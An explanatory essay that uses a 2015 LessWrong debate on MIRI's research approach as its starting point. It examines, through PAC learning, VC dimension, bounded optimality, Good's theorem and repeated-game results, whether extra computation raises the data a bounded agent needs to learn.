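# Does More Computation Make Learning Harder for a Bounded Agent?

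## What is the disagreement about added computation?

A bounded agent must learn and choose with a limited computation budget, which is the number of elementary steps and the amount of memory it may use. Its data are also limited. Machine learning, planning theory and the study of bounded rationality (how to reason well with scarce resources) all bear on what happens when the budget grows but the data do not. One view is that the agent starts to consider deeper, more connected and longer-range models, and needs more data to choose well among them. The opposing view is that extra computation can never make the problem harder, because the agent can leave it unused.

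Both views appear in a comment thread from the summer of 2015, each in a few sentences. The thread also contains a lot of confusion about what "harder" means.

### The 2015 exchange

The thread is in the comments on *MIRI's Approach*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence (AI). The post is by Nate Soares (So8res, 2015) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does technical research aimed at making smarter-than-human AI beneficial. Soares explained that MIRI looks for research problems that would stay unsolved even if the programmers had lots of computing power and the machine had a very simple goal.

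Soares's example, which MIRI (2015) had already published, is a computer the size of Jupiter that must fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nobody knew how to write a program to do this. Brute force can solve some other tasks, at least in theory. Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A program could treat every Turing machine (an idealized computer program) up to some complexity limit as a hypothesis about the box. It would discard the hypotheses that conflict with its observations, weight the rest by simplicity, and take the actions for which they predict the highest score. This method fails on the diamond task because the program would have to look inside a hypothesis to find the carbon atoms, and these hypotheses are opaque and output only predictions. Soares wanted researchers to work on tasks like this one, which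 they didn't know how to solve even by brute force.

Jacob Cannell, a commenter, objected that if a problem looks impossibly hard even with vast computing power, the computing power may be what makes it hard. Someone with that much computing power will naturally extrapolate their model of the world far into the future, where it branches and grows exponentially, and will then have to define sensible values over the result. Cannell thought it might be easier to start with a small model that doesn't grow this way and extend the model and the values together. He argued that children must learn in some similar way, since DNA has no room for a full set of adult values.

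Soares replied that with lots of computing power "you can always just... not use it". He thought the extra power would, at worst, make the problem no easier. He agreed with part of Cannell's point, that an algorithm that models the world from the inside can't extrapolate without limit because the computation it needs grows exponentially.

Another commenter sided with Cannell and gave the objection a new form. This commenter argued that a bounded agent with more computation ought to enlarge its models in four respects: the depth of its theories, their connectedness, the share of the variation in its observations that they explain, and how far ahead they reach. This would enlarge the branching factors and the hypothesis class, making learning harder, at least in the sense of statistical learning theory. The comment offers no derivation or example, and it doesn't define connectedness beyond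 tying it to an ordering of theories. The commenter also thought the effect could be useful, because a designer might one day prove that an agent grows less certain of its values as its resources grow, and acts more cautiously until it gets more training.

LessWrong now shows the account behind this comment as anonymous. It probably belonged to eli_sennesh, though the evidence is circumstantial. The commenter quotes Soares endorsing something by eli_sennesh, then replies in the first person, and Cannell elsewhere addresses an anonymous participant as Eli.

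### Data, steps and method

"Harder" had at least three meanings by this point. The anonymous comment claims that a learner with more computation needs more examples. Cannell's branching future seems to be a claim about the number of steps an agent must compute. If every moment has ten possible continuations, an agent that looks three moments ahead faces 1,000 futures, and one that looks ten moments ahead faces 10 billion. Working through them takes many steps, but it doesn't by itself require more data, because a single model of the world can generate all those futures. A chess program, for example, is given the rules, so it needs no examples to learn them, however large the tree of possible games.

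Kaj Sotala conceded that extra computing power might not make the problem harder, but he worried that assuming unlimited power leads researchers to focus on the wrong part of the search space. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and weights each by its simplicity. Such an agent has enough computing power to use one true model of the world, down to the atoms and below. A researcher who starts from AIXI therefore asks what happens to the goal of making diamond once the true model no longer has carbon atoms among its basic objects. In Sotala's account, a system with limited resources never has a single true model. It switches between coarse and fine models depending on whether the extra precision justifies the computing time, and the useful question is how to keep the concept of a carbon atom consistent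 across all of them.

Cannell then said that he too had meant conceptual difficulty, the difficulty of finding the right algorithm. For example, the workable way to simulate an infinite universe takes an amount of computation that doesn't depend on the size of the world, as in some computer games. A researcher who begins by imagining a giant computer may never think of it.

The essay *Unbounded analysis* makes a respectable case for assuming plentiful computation, using chess as its main example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, since no move necessarily follows from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching the tree of all legal moves. Nobody could run it, and it took another 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Still, Shannon, unlike Poe, understood what the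 work involved. The essay acknowledges that researchers can't run such programs, so some of their errors survive longer, and that they may assume away the thing that confused them. For instance, if an agent can simulate its own successor exactly, nobody has to explain how it could trust a successor more complex than itself.

Five years after the thread, *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020) generalized Soares's reply. It argues that removing a resource limit relaxes the problem. Any solution to the original problem also solves the relaxed one, so if the relaxed problem seems harder, someone has made a mistake. A commenter objected that some failures appear only in the limit of more data and computation. johnswentworth answered that this counts against one particular unlimited-resource algorithm, which researchers don't have to use.

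That seems right as logic, but it doesn't answer Sotala's worry, because a relaxed problem can be no harder than the original and still lead people to look in an unhelpful place. It also doesn't settle the anonymous comment's claim about scarce data, because the 2020 argument removes the limits on both data and computation. Learning theory provides the exact definitions and theorems for the case where computation grows and data stay scarce.

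### Hypothesis classes and sample complexity

The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces its subject with an example about papayas. Someone tastes several papayas, notes the colour and softness of each, and wants a rule that uses these two features to predict whether the next one will taste good. The hypothesis class is the set of rules or models from which the learner picks one. Here it might contain every rule of the form "tasty if the colour lies between these two values and the softness between those two". Each rule is a rectangle on a chart of colour against softness.

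The learner (or its designer) fixes the class of rules before seeing any data, and the learner then picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. The learner may overfit, choosing a rule that fits the sample but does worse on new cases. If the class includes the rule "exactly these papayas are tasty and no others", the learner can memorize the papayas it has tasted without learning to predict whether the next one will be tasty. A narrower class reduces this risk but may contain no good rule.

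Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. The accuracy parameter ε is the share of new cases on which the chosen rule may err. The confidence is 1 − δ, where δ is the probability of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the learner misses that accuracy. A class of rules is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable if some learner can reach any such accuracy and confidence with a finite number of examples. This guarantee must hold for every distribution of examples, so sample complexity is a worst-case figure. The guarantee also assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution.

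### The bound for a finite class

Suppose the class contains a finite number |H| of hypotheses, and one of them is perfect. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive a sufficient number of examples as follows.

Call a hypothesis bad if its error is greater than ε. A bad hypothesis gets any one random example right with probability less than 1 − ε. It therefore gets all m examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that at least one of them has a clean record is at most |H| × e^(−εm). The perfect hypothesis always has a clean record, so the learner always ends up with a hypothesis that has one, and it can fail only if some bad hypothesis has a clean record too. Require that probability to be at most δ, solve for m, and the result is

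m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is, at most 10% errors with 95% confidence:

| Hypotheses in the class | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|
| 2^10 (about a thousand) | 100 |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 169 |
| 2^100 (about 10^30) | 724 |

The number of examples sufficient for learning grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses in the class. Going from a thousand hypotheses to a million adds 69 examples, and doubling a class of any size adds about 7. The textbook considers it a fairly mild restriction to limit the class to C++ programs of up to 10^9 bits. The number of such programs has some 300 million digits, but the formula gives about 6.9 billion examples. If each added layer of depth in a model multiplied the number of hypotheses by ten, the class would grow exponentially with depth, while the sufficient number of examples would grow only linearly. So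 for this guarantee, the anonymous commenter is right that adding hypotheses increases the number of examples, but the increase is much smaller than an exponential explosion of hypotheses suggests.

Searching a large class of hypotheses can take far too many steps even when few examples are enough to learn it. For the class of 2^100 hypotheses, 724 examples are enough, but a learner that checked a billion hypotheses a second would need about 40 trillion years to go through them all. Faster searches are known for many classes, but not for all. The lecture notes *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2024) discuss a theorem that, under a very common assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time learner can reliably beat random guessing on every distribution that some rule of limited size fits perfectly.

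In at least one formal agent, the computation budget determines the hypothesis class. Yudkowsky (2015) describes AIXItl, a variant of AIXI that considers only hypotheses of length at most l that a computer can evaluate within time t. There are fewer than 2^(l+1) programs of up to l bits, so in the papaya setting each extra bit of permitted length would add about 7 examples to the bound. Raising t admits programs that were too slow under the old limit, but if l is fixed, the class still has fewer than 2^(l+1) programs. Even in this simple case, the effect of more computation on the class depends on which limit is raised.

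### VC dimension

The finite-class bound gives a sufficient number of examples, but it doesn't show that a learner with a larger class needs more. Sutherland warns that with upper bounds alone, we can't tell whether a learner will really fail or the proof was just not good enough. The bound can be far higher than necessary, as it is for the rectangles. If each rectangle's four edges are stored as 64-bit numbers, the class has at most 2^256 members, and the formula gives 1,805 examples. But an exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning* guides the reader to a proof that 4 ln(4/δ)/ε examples suffice, which is 176 at the same ε and δ. That result holds even for the infinite class of rectangles with any real numbers as edges.

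The important quantity is the number of different ways the class can label the data. The VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way. For rectangles it is four. If four papayas form a diamond on the chart, some rectangle contains exactly the tasty ones, whichever ones those are. No set of five points works, because a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points also contains the fifth. In a finite class the VC dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of |H|, because labelling d points in every way requires 2^d different hypotheses.

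The VC dimension also gives lower bounds, which the counting argument can't. Suppose a class has VC dimension d and the learner gets m examples. Sutherland proves that if m is at most d/2, then for every learning algorithm there is a distribution on which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though the class contains a perfect hypothesis for that distribution. The proof spreads the probability evenly over 2m points that the class can label in every possible way. The sample covers at most half of these points, and the learner can only guess the labels of the rest, so its average error is at least 1/4. When m is greater than d/2, the worst-case error still exceeds (d − 1)/(32m) with probability above 1/100. The number of examples required therefore rises in proportion to d. A class with finite d is learnable, but if d is infinite, no fixed number of examples is enough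 for all distributions.

There is a real theorem behind the anonymous comment. If added computation raises the VC dimension of the class that the learner has to cover, worst-case sample complexity goes up. It is less clear how well this applies to an actual agent. Sutherland cautions that such bounds tend to be extremely worst-case and may not be informative about the problems a person is likely to meet. According to the notes, VC theory also has no objective notion of a simple hypothesis. It measures the variety within a set of hypotheses, not how complex each one is. A class that contains only one model has VC dimension zero, even if that model has a thousand densely connected layers, because the learner has nothing to choose. By this measure, depth and connectedness increase the data needed only to the extent that they let the class label cases in more ways.

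The basic theory also leaves out much of what an agent does. YVLIAZ, another participant in the 2015 thread, objected that the PAC model covers only supervised learning, where every example comes with its correct label, and not learning over time. This omission matters most for the comment's fourth respect, how far ahead the models reach. An agent's planning horizon is how many steps ahead it looks when it chooses, and the papaya example has no such horizon.

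### Approximation error, estimation error and the benchmark

A perfect hypothesis may not exist. Two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different, and then no rule based on colour and softness can be right about both. In learning theory, the learner's error therefore only has to come within ε of the lowest error that any hypothesis in a given class achieves. The hypothesis with that lowest error is the benchmark against which the learner's result is measured.

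The learner's error now has two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best hypothesis in the class, and estimation error is the additional error from choosing a hypothesis on limited data. Enlarging the class can lower the approximation error and never raises it, but tends to raise the estimation error. Reducing the estimation error also takes more data than before. Sutherland quotes a lower bound under which the worst-case estimation error is at least √(d/(320m)) with probability at least 1/64. Under a bound of this form, halving the error takes four times as many examples.

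The tradeoff between the two parts can be illustrated with invented numbers. In a small class, the best rule errs on 12% of papayas, and a learner with 200 examples does 3 percentage points worse, at 15%. In a larger class, the best rule errs on only 5%, but a learner with 200 examples does 14 points worse than that, at 19%, so the learner with the larger class has the higher error. If estimation error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the sample size, then with 10,000 examples the error rates fall to about 12.4% for the small class and 7% for the larger one.

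A learner might have enough computation for the larger class but only 200 examples, and still use the small class. It errs on 15% of papayas, as it would with less computation. That is 3 points worse than the best rule in the small class and 10 points worse than the best rule in the large class. Soares's reply continues to use the small class as the benchmark. The anonymous commenter switches to the large class, since an agent that can handle bigger models "ought to" adopt them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an agent with more computation has to be judged against the best rule in the larger class and, if it doesn't, whether it can learn from 200 papayas that the smaller class is the better choice.

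## Can extra computation hurt an agent that may leave it unused?

Soares's remark that nobody has to use all their computing power assumes free disposal, the economists' term for the ability to leave a resource unused without penalty. Under this assumption, a short proof shows that a larger computation budget can't increase the number of examples an agent needs if the task, benchmark and required accuracy stay the same.

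Fix a benchmark, such as the best rule in the small class of papaya rules, an accuracy ε, and a confidence 1 − δ. Let L(C) be the set of learning programs that run within budget C. Let m(C) be the smallest number of examples with which at least one program in L(C) comes within ε of the benchmark with probability at least 1 − δ. If the budget rises from C to C′, every program that runs within C also runs within C′, so L(C′) contains L(C). A program that succeeds with m(C) examples is therefore still available, so m(C′) ≤ m(C).

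The proof uses no learning theory, and it works equally well for average reward or any other fixed measure of success. But it shows only that some program in L(C′) does as well as before. It doesn't identify that program, and an actual agent may run a different one.

### The best program for a given machine

The study of bounded rationality has its own version of the argument. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian start from the perfectly rational agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected utility (utility is a numerical score for how good an outcome is). No computer can play tournament chess this way, because the clock runs while it calculates. They therefore ask which behaviour is feasible on a given machine, meaning that some program on it produces the right actions at the right moments. A bounded-optimal agent runs the machine's program with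 the highest expected utility. A personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any of 2^(2^26) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them must have the best expected score in tournament chess, even if nobody knows which.

If a new machine can reproduce everything the old one did, its best program is at least as good as the old machine's best. In Russell and Subramanian's simplest case, an agent has three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. They prove that with a known deadline, the best program is the single procedure with the highest expected reward among those that finish in time. With a deadline of 6 seconds, that is the 5-second procedure. On a machine twice as fast, the 7-second procedure takes only 3.5 seconds, so the agent can expect a reward of 0.7 instead of 0.5. More speed can let more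 procedures finish in time and never makes one miss the deadline.

### Good's theorem on free evidence

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a similar result about information: a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Frank Ramsey had sketched the idea in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson published an early form of the argument in 1931.

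Suppose a shopper can buy a crate of papayas. She would make $40 on a good crate and lose $60 on a bad one, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Buying now has an expected value of −$10, so she declines and gets nothing. If she can first taste a papaya for free, and the taste reveals whether the crate is good, she'll buy only a good crate. Her expected gain is then $20.

Skyrms gives the general proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. Let g(k, j) be the utility of act j when the evidence is k, multiplied by the probability of k. Someone who decides now must pick one act for all results, and gets an expected utility equal to the maximum over j of the sum of g(k, j) over k. Waiting for the evidence lets them pick the best act for each result, which raises or preserves that value, since they now get the sum over k of the maximum of g(k, j) over j. The two values are equal if the same act is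 best whatever the evidence is.

Skyrms extends the theorem to an agent that receives no new observations and only thinks. The theorem still holds if the agent regards its own thinking as unbiased. Roughly, this means that if the agent supposes it will end up 70% confident in a claim, then on that supposition it must already consider the claim 70% likely. Ulysses doesn't satisfy this condition when he expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are harmless, so he has good reason to prevent himself from hearing the song or acting on it.

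For an agent that meets the conditions, Good's theorem is stronger than the free-disposal argument, because it gives the agent a reason to use the free resource. But the expectation in the theorem is based on the agent's own probabilities, so an agent with badly mistaken probabilities can expect to gain from more thinking and still end up worse off. The proof also assumes that observing something doesn't change it. In Skyrms's counterexample, which comes from a film, Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes.

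### A benchmark that moves with the budget

The anonymous commenter who claimed that more computation makes learning harder wrote as a supporter of bounded rationality. That makes sense, because a bounded-optimal agent runs the best program possible on its machine. If a larger machine makes a better program possible, an agent that performs exactly as before is further from bounded-optimal.

Russell and Subramanian also prove a theorem about agents that learn their decision procedures. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one of its kind, and the agent's estimate of each procedure's quality is within ε_q of the truth, then the finished agent is within ε + 2ε_q of the best program for its machine. The estimation error counts twice because the agent may overrate the procedures it picks and underrate the ones it rejects. For suitable programming languages, the number of examples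 that guarantees this accuracy grows polynomially with the complexity of the procedures. A machine that can run more complex procedures may therefore need more data to stay equally close to its own best program, although that program may be better.

The same thing happens with hypothesis classes. Suppose a learner picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors on n examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that one given hypothesis has a sample error more than t away from its true error is at most 2e^(−2nt²). The chance that this happens to any of the |H| hypotheses is at most |H| times as large. Set that equal to δ and solve for t:

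t = sqrt((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

The chosen hypothesis may look up to t better than it is, and the best one up to t worse. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimation error is at most 2t, which equals 2·sqrt((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

Now suppose an agent with a small budget can search a class of 2^10 hypotheses, each described in 10 bits, and the best of them errs on 20% of cases. An agent with a large budget can search 2^100 hypotheses, each described in 100 bits, and the best of them errs on 5%. With δ = 0.05, adding the bound to the best error gives these guarantees:

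| Class | Best error | Guaranteed error, 2,000 examples | Guaranteed error, 20,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-bit | 0.20 | 0.303 | 0.233 |
| 100-bit | 0.05 | 0.320 | 0.135 |

These are guarantees, not measured errors, so either learner may do much better than its guarantee. With 2,000 examples, the learner with the larger class may well have the lower true error. The two guarantees cross at about 2,500 examples.

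The same formula gives the number of examples that suffices for a chosen target:

| Target | 10-bit class | 100-bit class |
|---|---|---|
| Error of at most 0.30 | 2,125 | 2,337 |
| Error of at most 0.25 | 8,497 | 3,651 |
| Error of at most 0.15 | impossible | 14,601 |
| Within 0.05 of the best in the class | 8,497 | 58,403 |

Soares is right about a fixed target error. An agent with the large budget can use whichever class needs fewer examples, so it never needs more than an agent with the small budget, and it needs fewer than half as many to get its error below 0.25. But the anonymous commenter is right about a target that moves with the budget, since coming within 0.05 of the best hypothesis the agent can search takes almost seven times as many examples with the large budget as with the small one.

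I think "harder" is better defined against a fixed target if we care how many mistakes the agent makes. The person eating the papayas gains nothing from a learner that comes very close to a poor benchmark. The moving benchmark is useful for measuring how much of the machine's potential the agent is wasting.

### When rivals gain computation too

The free-disposal proof assumes that the task stays the same when the budget grows and that idle computation carries no penalty. For the proof to apply to an actual agent, the agent must also know how much computation to leave idle, and its learning rule must not use the whole budget by default.

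The task may change if the agent has rivals. When everyone's computers improve, the agent has to predict more complex behaviour from them, and leaving its own computer idle won't bring back the old task.

In *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization*, Masoumian and Wright (2024) study a learner that repeatedly plays a simple game against a rival whose strategy is fixed but unknown. The rival's next move depends on the last m rounds, so the learner has to treat each possible sequence of m rounds as a separate situation. If both players have two possible moves, each round can go four ways, so there are 16 situations for a rival that remembers two rounds, about a million for one that remembers ten, and 4^m in general. Masoumian and Wright prove that in the worst case, the learner's regret (the reward it loses compared with the best policy against that rival)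 must grow exponentially with m, whatever algorithm it uses. More memory can therefore make learning much harder, but here the memory belongs to the rival, not the learner.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that against opponents who remember a fixed number of rounds, some best response uses only that many rounds too. Without such a limit, the number of situations grows exponentially as play goes on, so *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) restricts part of its analysis to players with bounded memory. But *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows that when players' moves also change the state of play, learning can be statistically hard even against an adversary with no memory.

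In 2015, the anonymous commenter raised a more extreme case, arguing that two agents with no fixed limit on their computation can't reason about each other. If each predicts the other by running the other's program, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on without end. Finite budgets stop this regress, but an agent still can't simulate every step of a rival with the same budget and have steps left to choose its own move.

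Game theorists call a related difficulty the grain of truth problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players learn to predict one another if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", that is, if they give some probability to the strategies their opponents actually use. Each player chooses a best response to its beliefs, so the set of strategies the players consider possible must also contain the best responses to beliefs about those same strategies. A player who does more computation may arrive at a strategy outside that set.

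Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show that even perfectly rational players can be unpredictable to their rivals. In matching pennies, A wins if the two coins show the same side and B wins if they differ. Suppose B has been alternating and A expects tails next, so A plays tails. If B is good at prediction, B foresees this and plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them randomizes. A perfectly rational player randomizes only when both moves have exactly the same expected value, and that has probability zero if the players' private valuations of the prizes come from a continuous range. The theorem covers every learning rule, including those of players who plan ahead. In their preprint, Foster and Young claim that at least one player's prediction is badly wrong in almost every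 round, but in the published abstract they claim this only for a positive fraction of rounds.

In theory, the regress can be avoided. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set. An earlier paper, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), claimed a solution, but Wyeth and colleagues write that it didn't fully formulate or prove one for Kalai and Lehrer's problem. Players in the 2025 construction consult a "reflective oracle", an idealized device that answers questions about what a program is likely to do, even if that program consults the oracle too. If a program queries the oracle about which of two moves it is more likely to make and then makes the other, the oracle answers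 at random, and each move has a probability of one half.

Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply here because it relies on shifting the payoffs by arbitrary real numbers, which this construction rules out. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players who use it in a known repeated game eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. But a computer can only approximate the oracle, and it can't determine how close its current approximation is. The theorem also doesn't bound the number of rounds needed, so it resolves the commenter's paradox in principle but doesn't establish how much data a bounded agent needs to predict an equally powerful rival.

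More computation can also leave both players worse off without making either harder to predict. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If players with unlimited computation play a known number of rounds, constant defection is the only equilibrium. Both should defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

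If both players gain unlimited computation, each can still run its old program. But the cooperative pair of programs is no longer an equilibrium, so at least one player would gain by switching. Free disposal fails here for a strategic reason. Leaving computation unused protects a player only if the other player does the same, or if the player can prove that it has given up the computation.

### The cost of leaving computation idle

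An agent without rivals can often idle without losing utility. Russell and Subramanian define a fixed deadline so that an action has the same utility at any time before it. In other tasks, each second of delay reduces utility, and they show that the best program then runs the procedure with the highest expected reward after subtracting the utility lost while it runs. An agent with a faster machine can stop computing and act, so this loss gives it no reason to wait.

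Deciding when to stop computing also takes computation. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than making the original decision. Skyrms describes an agent that always accepts more free information before it acts. If more is always available, the agent never acts, even though each step looked like a good idea on its own.

Skyrms also gives an example in which the agent keeps changing its mind. A demon who is good at predicting choices puts $1,000 in box A if she expects the agent to take B, and $1,100 in box B if she expects it to take A. The agent leans towards B, realizes that the demon probably foresaw this and switches to A, then switches back for the same reason. A larger computation budget allows more rounds of this without producing a decision. Skyrms proposes judging a way of deliberating as a whole, including the chance that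 it never produces a decision. One safeguard he suggests is a time limit with a default choice.

### Agents that use whatever they have

An agent that has just received a bigger computer can avoid harm without any theory by running its old program, but an agent built for the bigger computer from the start has no old program to run. To avoid harm in the example with two classes, it would have to know that the smaller class has the better guarantee with 2,000 examples and the worse one with 20,000. That depends on the best error in each class, which the agent doesn't know in advance, and methods for finding out have their own drawbacks.

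Many learning rules don't make this choice. AIXItl considers every hypothesis that its limits allow. If a learner always searches the largest class it can handle and has only 2,000 examples, an upgrade would worsen its guarantee in the example from 0.303 to 0.320. The damage can be much greater in repeated games. Masoumian and Wright describe a naive learner that tracks as many past rounds as the rival could possibly remember. With two moves per player, a learner that tracks ten rounds against a rival who remembers two has to handle over a million situations, when 16 would be enough. Their own algorithm learns the rival's memory length during play, with a penalty that grows only linearly with the number of candidate lengths.

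The default can do harm even when the agent has nothing to learn. Suppose the deadline for the earlier procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, falls at random between 0 and 10 seconds. The agent always runs the longest procedure that fits in memory, and its machine has room for only the first two. The 5-second procedure finishes in time with probability 0.5 and is then worth 0.5, so the expected reward is 0.25. After a memory upgrade, the agent switches to the 7-second procedure, which finishes in time with probability 0.3 and is then worth 0.7, so the expected reward falls to 0.21. The best program for the upgraded machine still earns 0.25, and the agent earns less only because it always runs the longest procedure that fits. Some planners also do worse with a longer horizon, and free disposal would help them only if they could tell when to stop looking ahead.

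## Do deeper or longer computations need more data to learn?

The anonymous commenter of 2015 assumed that more computation enlarges the hypothesis class. An agent can use more computation by storing more parameters, the numbers that learning adjusts, or by running a deeper or longer calculation on the same parameters. The second case is the harder test of the commenter's claim, because only the running time grows. Several theorems show that longer running time alone can raise worst-case sample complexity, but their proofs require parameters of unlimited precision.

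### Running time and the VC dimension

*Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers* (Goldberg and Jerrum, 1995) considers rules that a program computes from k real-valued parameters in at most t steps. Each step is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, a comparison that decides what the program does next, or an output. For example, each papaya rectangle has four parameters, one for each edge, and a program can check whether a papaya lies inside it in nine steps (four subtractions, four comparisons and an output).

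Goldberg and Jerrum prove that the VC dimension of such a class is at most

2k(2t + log₂(8e))

which is about 4kt + 9k. The textbook Anthony and Bartlett (2009), in *Neural Network Learning*, gives the slightly smaller bound 4kt + 8k. For the rectangles, Goldberg and Jerrum's formula gives about 180, although the true VC dimension is four.

The proof treats the k parameters as unknowns. Each step can at most double the degree of the expressions computed so far, so after t steps no degree exceeds 2^t. Each comparison splits the program's path in two, so there are at most 2^t different comparisons. The program's answer on a given case depends only on whether certain polynomials in the k unknowns are positive, negative or zero. Hugh Warren's 1968 theorem limits how many combinations of signs a set of polynomials can have. Labelling v cases in every possible way takes at least 2^v combinations,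 so the theorem also limits v. This limit depends on the logarithms of the degrees and of the number of comparisons, so the VC dimension grows at most in proportion to t, even though the degrees and the number of comparisons may grow exponentially.

Goldberg and Jerrum also construct a class whose VC dimension is of order kt, so nobody can improve the bound by more than a constant factor. For some classes, running the rules for twice as long therefore roughly doubles the number of examples needed in the worst case. This supports the commenter, but the number grows in proportion to running time, not exponentially. Goldberg and Jerrum conclude that the real barrier to learning such rules efficiently is the computation needed to find a good one, since a moderate-sized sample contains enough information.

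### Depth in neural networks

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of earlier units by adjustable weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A very common choice of function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, asked how much depth matters if the number of weights stays the same. They write W for the number of weights and L for the number of layers. Together with earlier results, their theorems give the following picture:

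| Function applied by each unit | Largest VC dimension |
|---|---|
| Piecewise constant (for example, output 0 or 1) | order W·log W, at any depth |
| Piecewise linear (for example, ReLU) | between orders WL·log(W/L) and WL·log W |
| Piecewise polynomial | at most order WL² + WL·log W |

For ReLU networks, the upper and lower bounds are of the same order unless the network has almost as many layers as weights. Doubling the depth without adding weights therefore roughly doubles the largest VC dimension the network can have.

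The lower bound is for a specially designed network, and other networks of the same size and depth may have a much smaller VC dimension. In the upper bound for ReLU networks, a weight near the input counts for more than one near the output, because its effect passes through more layers. If nearly all the weights are close to the output, the bound depends very little on the number of layers.

### How extra layers read labels from a weight

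The proof of the lower bound uses a technique called bit extraction, in which the network stores labels in the digits of its weights. Suppose there are n crates of papayas with m papayas in each, and the network has to reproduce an arbitrary list of which papayas are tasty. It keeps one weight for each crate. If a crate holds four papayas and they are tasty, not tasty, tasty and tasty, the crate's weight is 0.1011 in binary, or 0.6875 in decimal. The input names a crate and a papaya, and the network then works as follows:

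1. The first layer picks out the weight for the named crate, 0.6875.
2. The next layers double it to 1.375. This is at least 1, so the first digit is 1. They subtract 1 and pass on 0.375.
3. Further layers double 0.375 to 0.75. This is less than 1, so the second digit is 0, and they pass on 0.75.
4. Doubling gives 1.5, so the third digit is 1 and the remainder is 0.5. Doubling again gives 1, so the fourth digit is 1 and nothing remains.
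5. The last layers output the digit in the position of the named papaya.

The designer can choose the digits freely, so the network can label all n × m papayas in every possible way, and its VC dimension is at least nm. Bigger crates require more digits in each weight and more layers to read them, but hardly any more weights.

This doubling procedure is essentially the one that Anthony and Bartlett use to show that the running-time bound is tight. A ReLU network can't make a sharp comparison with 1, because its output changes continuously with its input. Bartlett and colleagues therefore use steep ramps, narrow enough to fit between neighbouring m-digit numbers. They also extract r digits at once, using a block of five layers to test which of 2^r equal intervals contains the number. This produces the logarithmic factor in their lower bound. They prove that bit extraction can't improve their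 lower bound by more than a constant factor.

If each block reads one digit, their construction has 3 + 5m layers and 2 + n + 32m weights. With 10,000 weights in total, it gives these figures:

| Digits in each stored weight | Layers | Stored weights | VC dimension at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53 | 9,678 | 96,780 |
| 20 | 103 | 9,358 | 187,160 |
| 40 | 203 | 8,718 | 348,720 |

In each row, the VC dimension in the last column equals the number of stored digits. The extra layers raise the VC dimension only because the weights contain more digits for them to read.

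This also suggests why depth has no such effect in networks of piecewise-constant units. A unit that outputs only 0 or 1 can pass on a digit but not a remainder such as 0.375, so later layers cannot extract any more digits. Bartlett and colleagues note that their lower bound also holds for piecewise-constant units if the network can include units that pass on their input unchanged.

The result also depends on what counts as one step. The floor function, which rounds a number down to a whole number, lets a program reach a distant digit almost directly. Anthony and Bartlett show that if a program could compute it in a single step, k parameters and T steps could give a VC dimension of order k·2^T. With the sine function, a single parameter is enough for an infinite VC dimension. Goldberg and Jerrum give the example of rules with one parameter, y, that label x positive when sin(xy) is at least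 zero. They observe that in ordinary arithmetic, the amount of information a program can extract from a real number is proportional to its running time.

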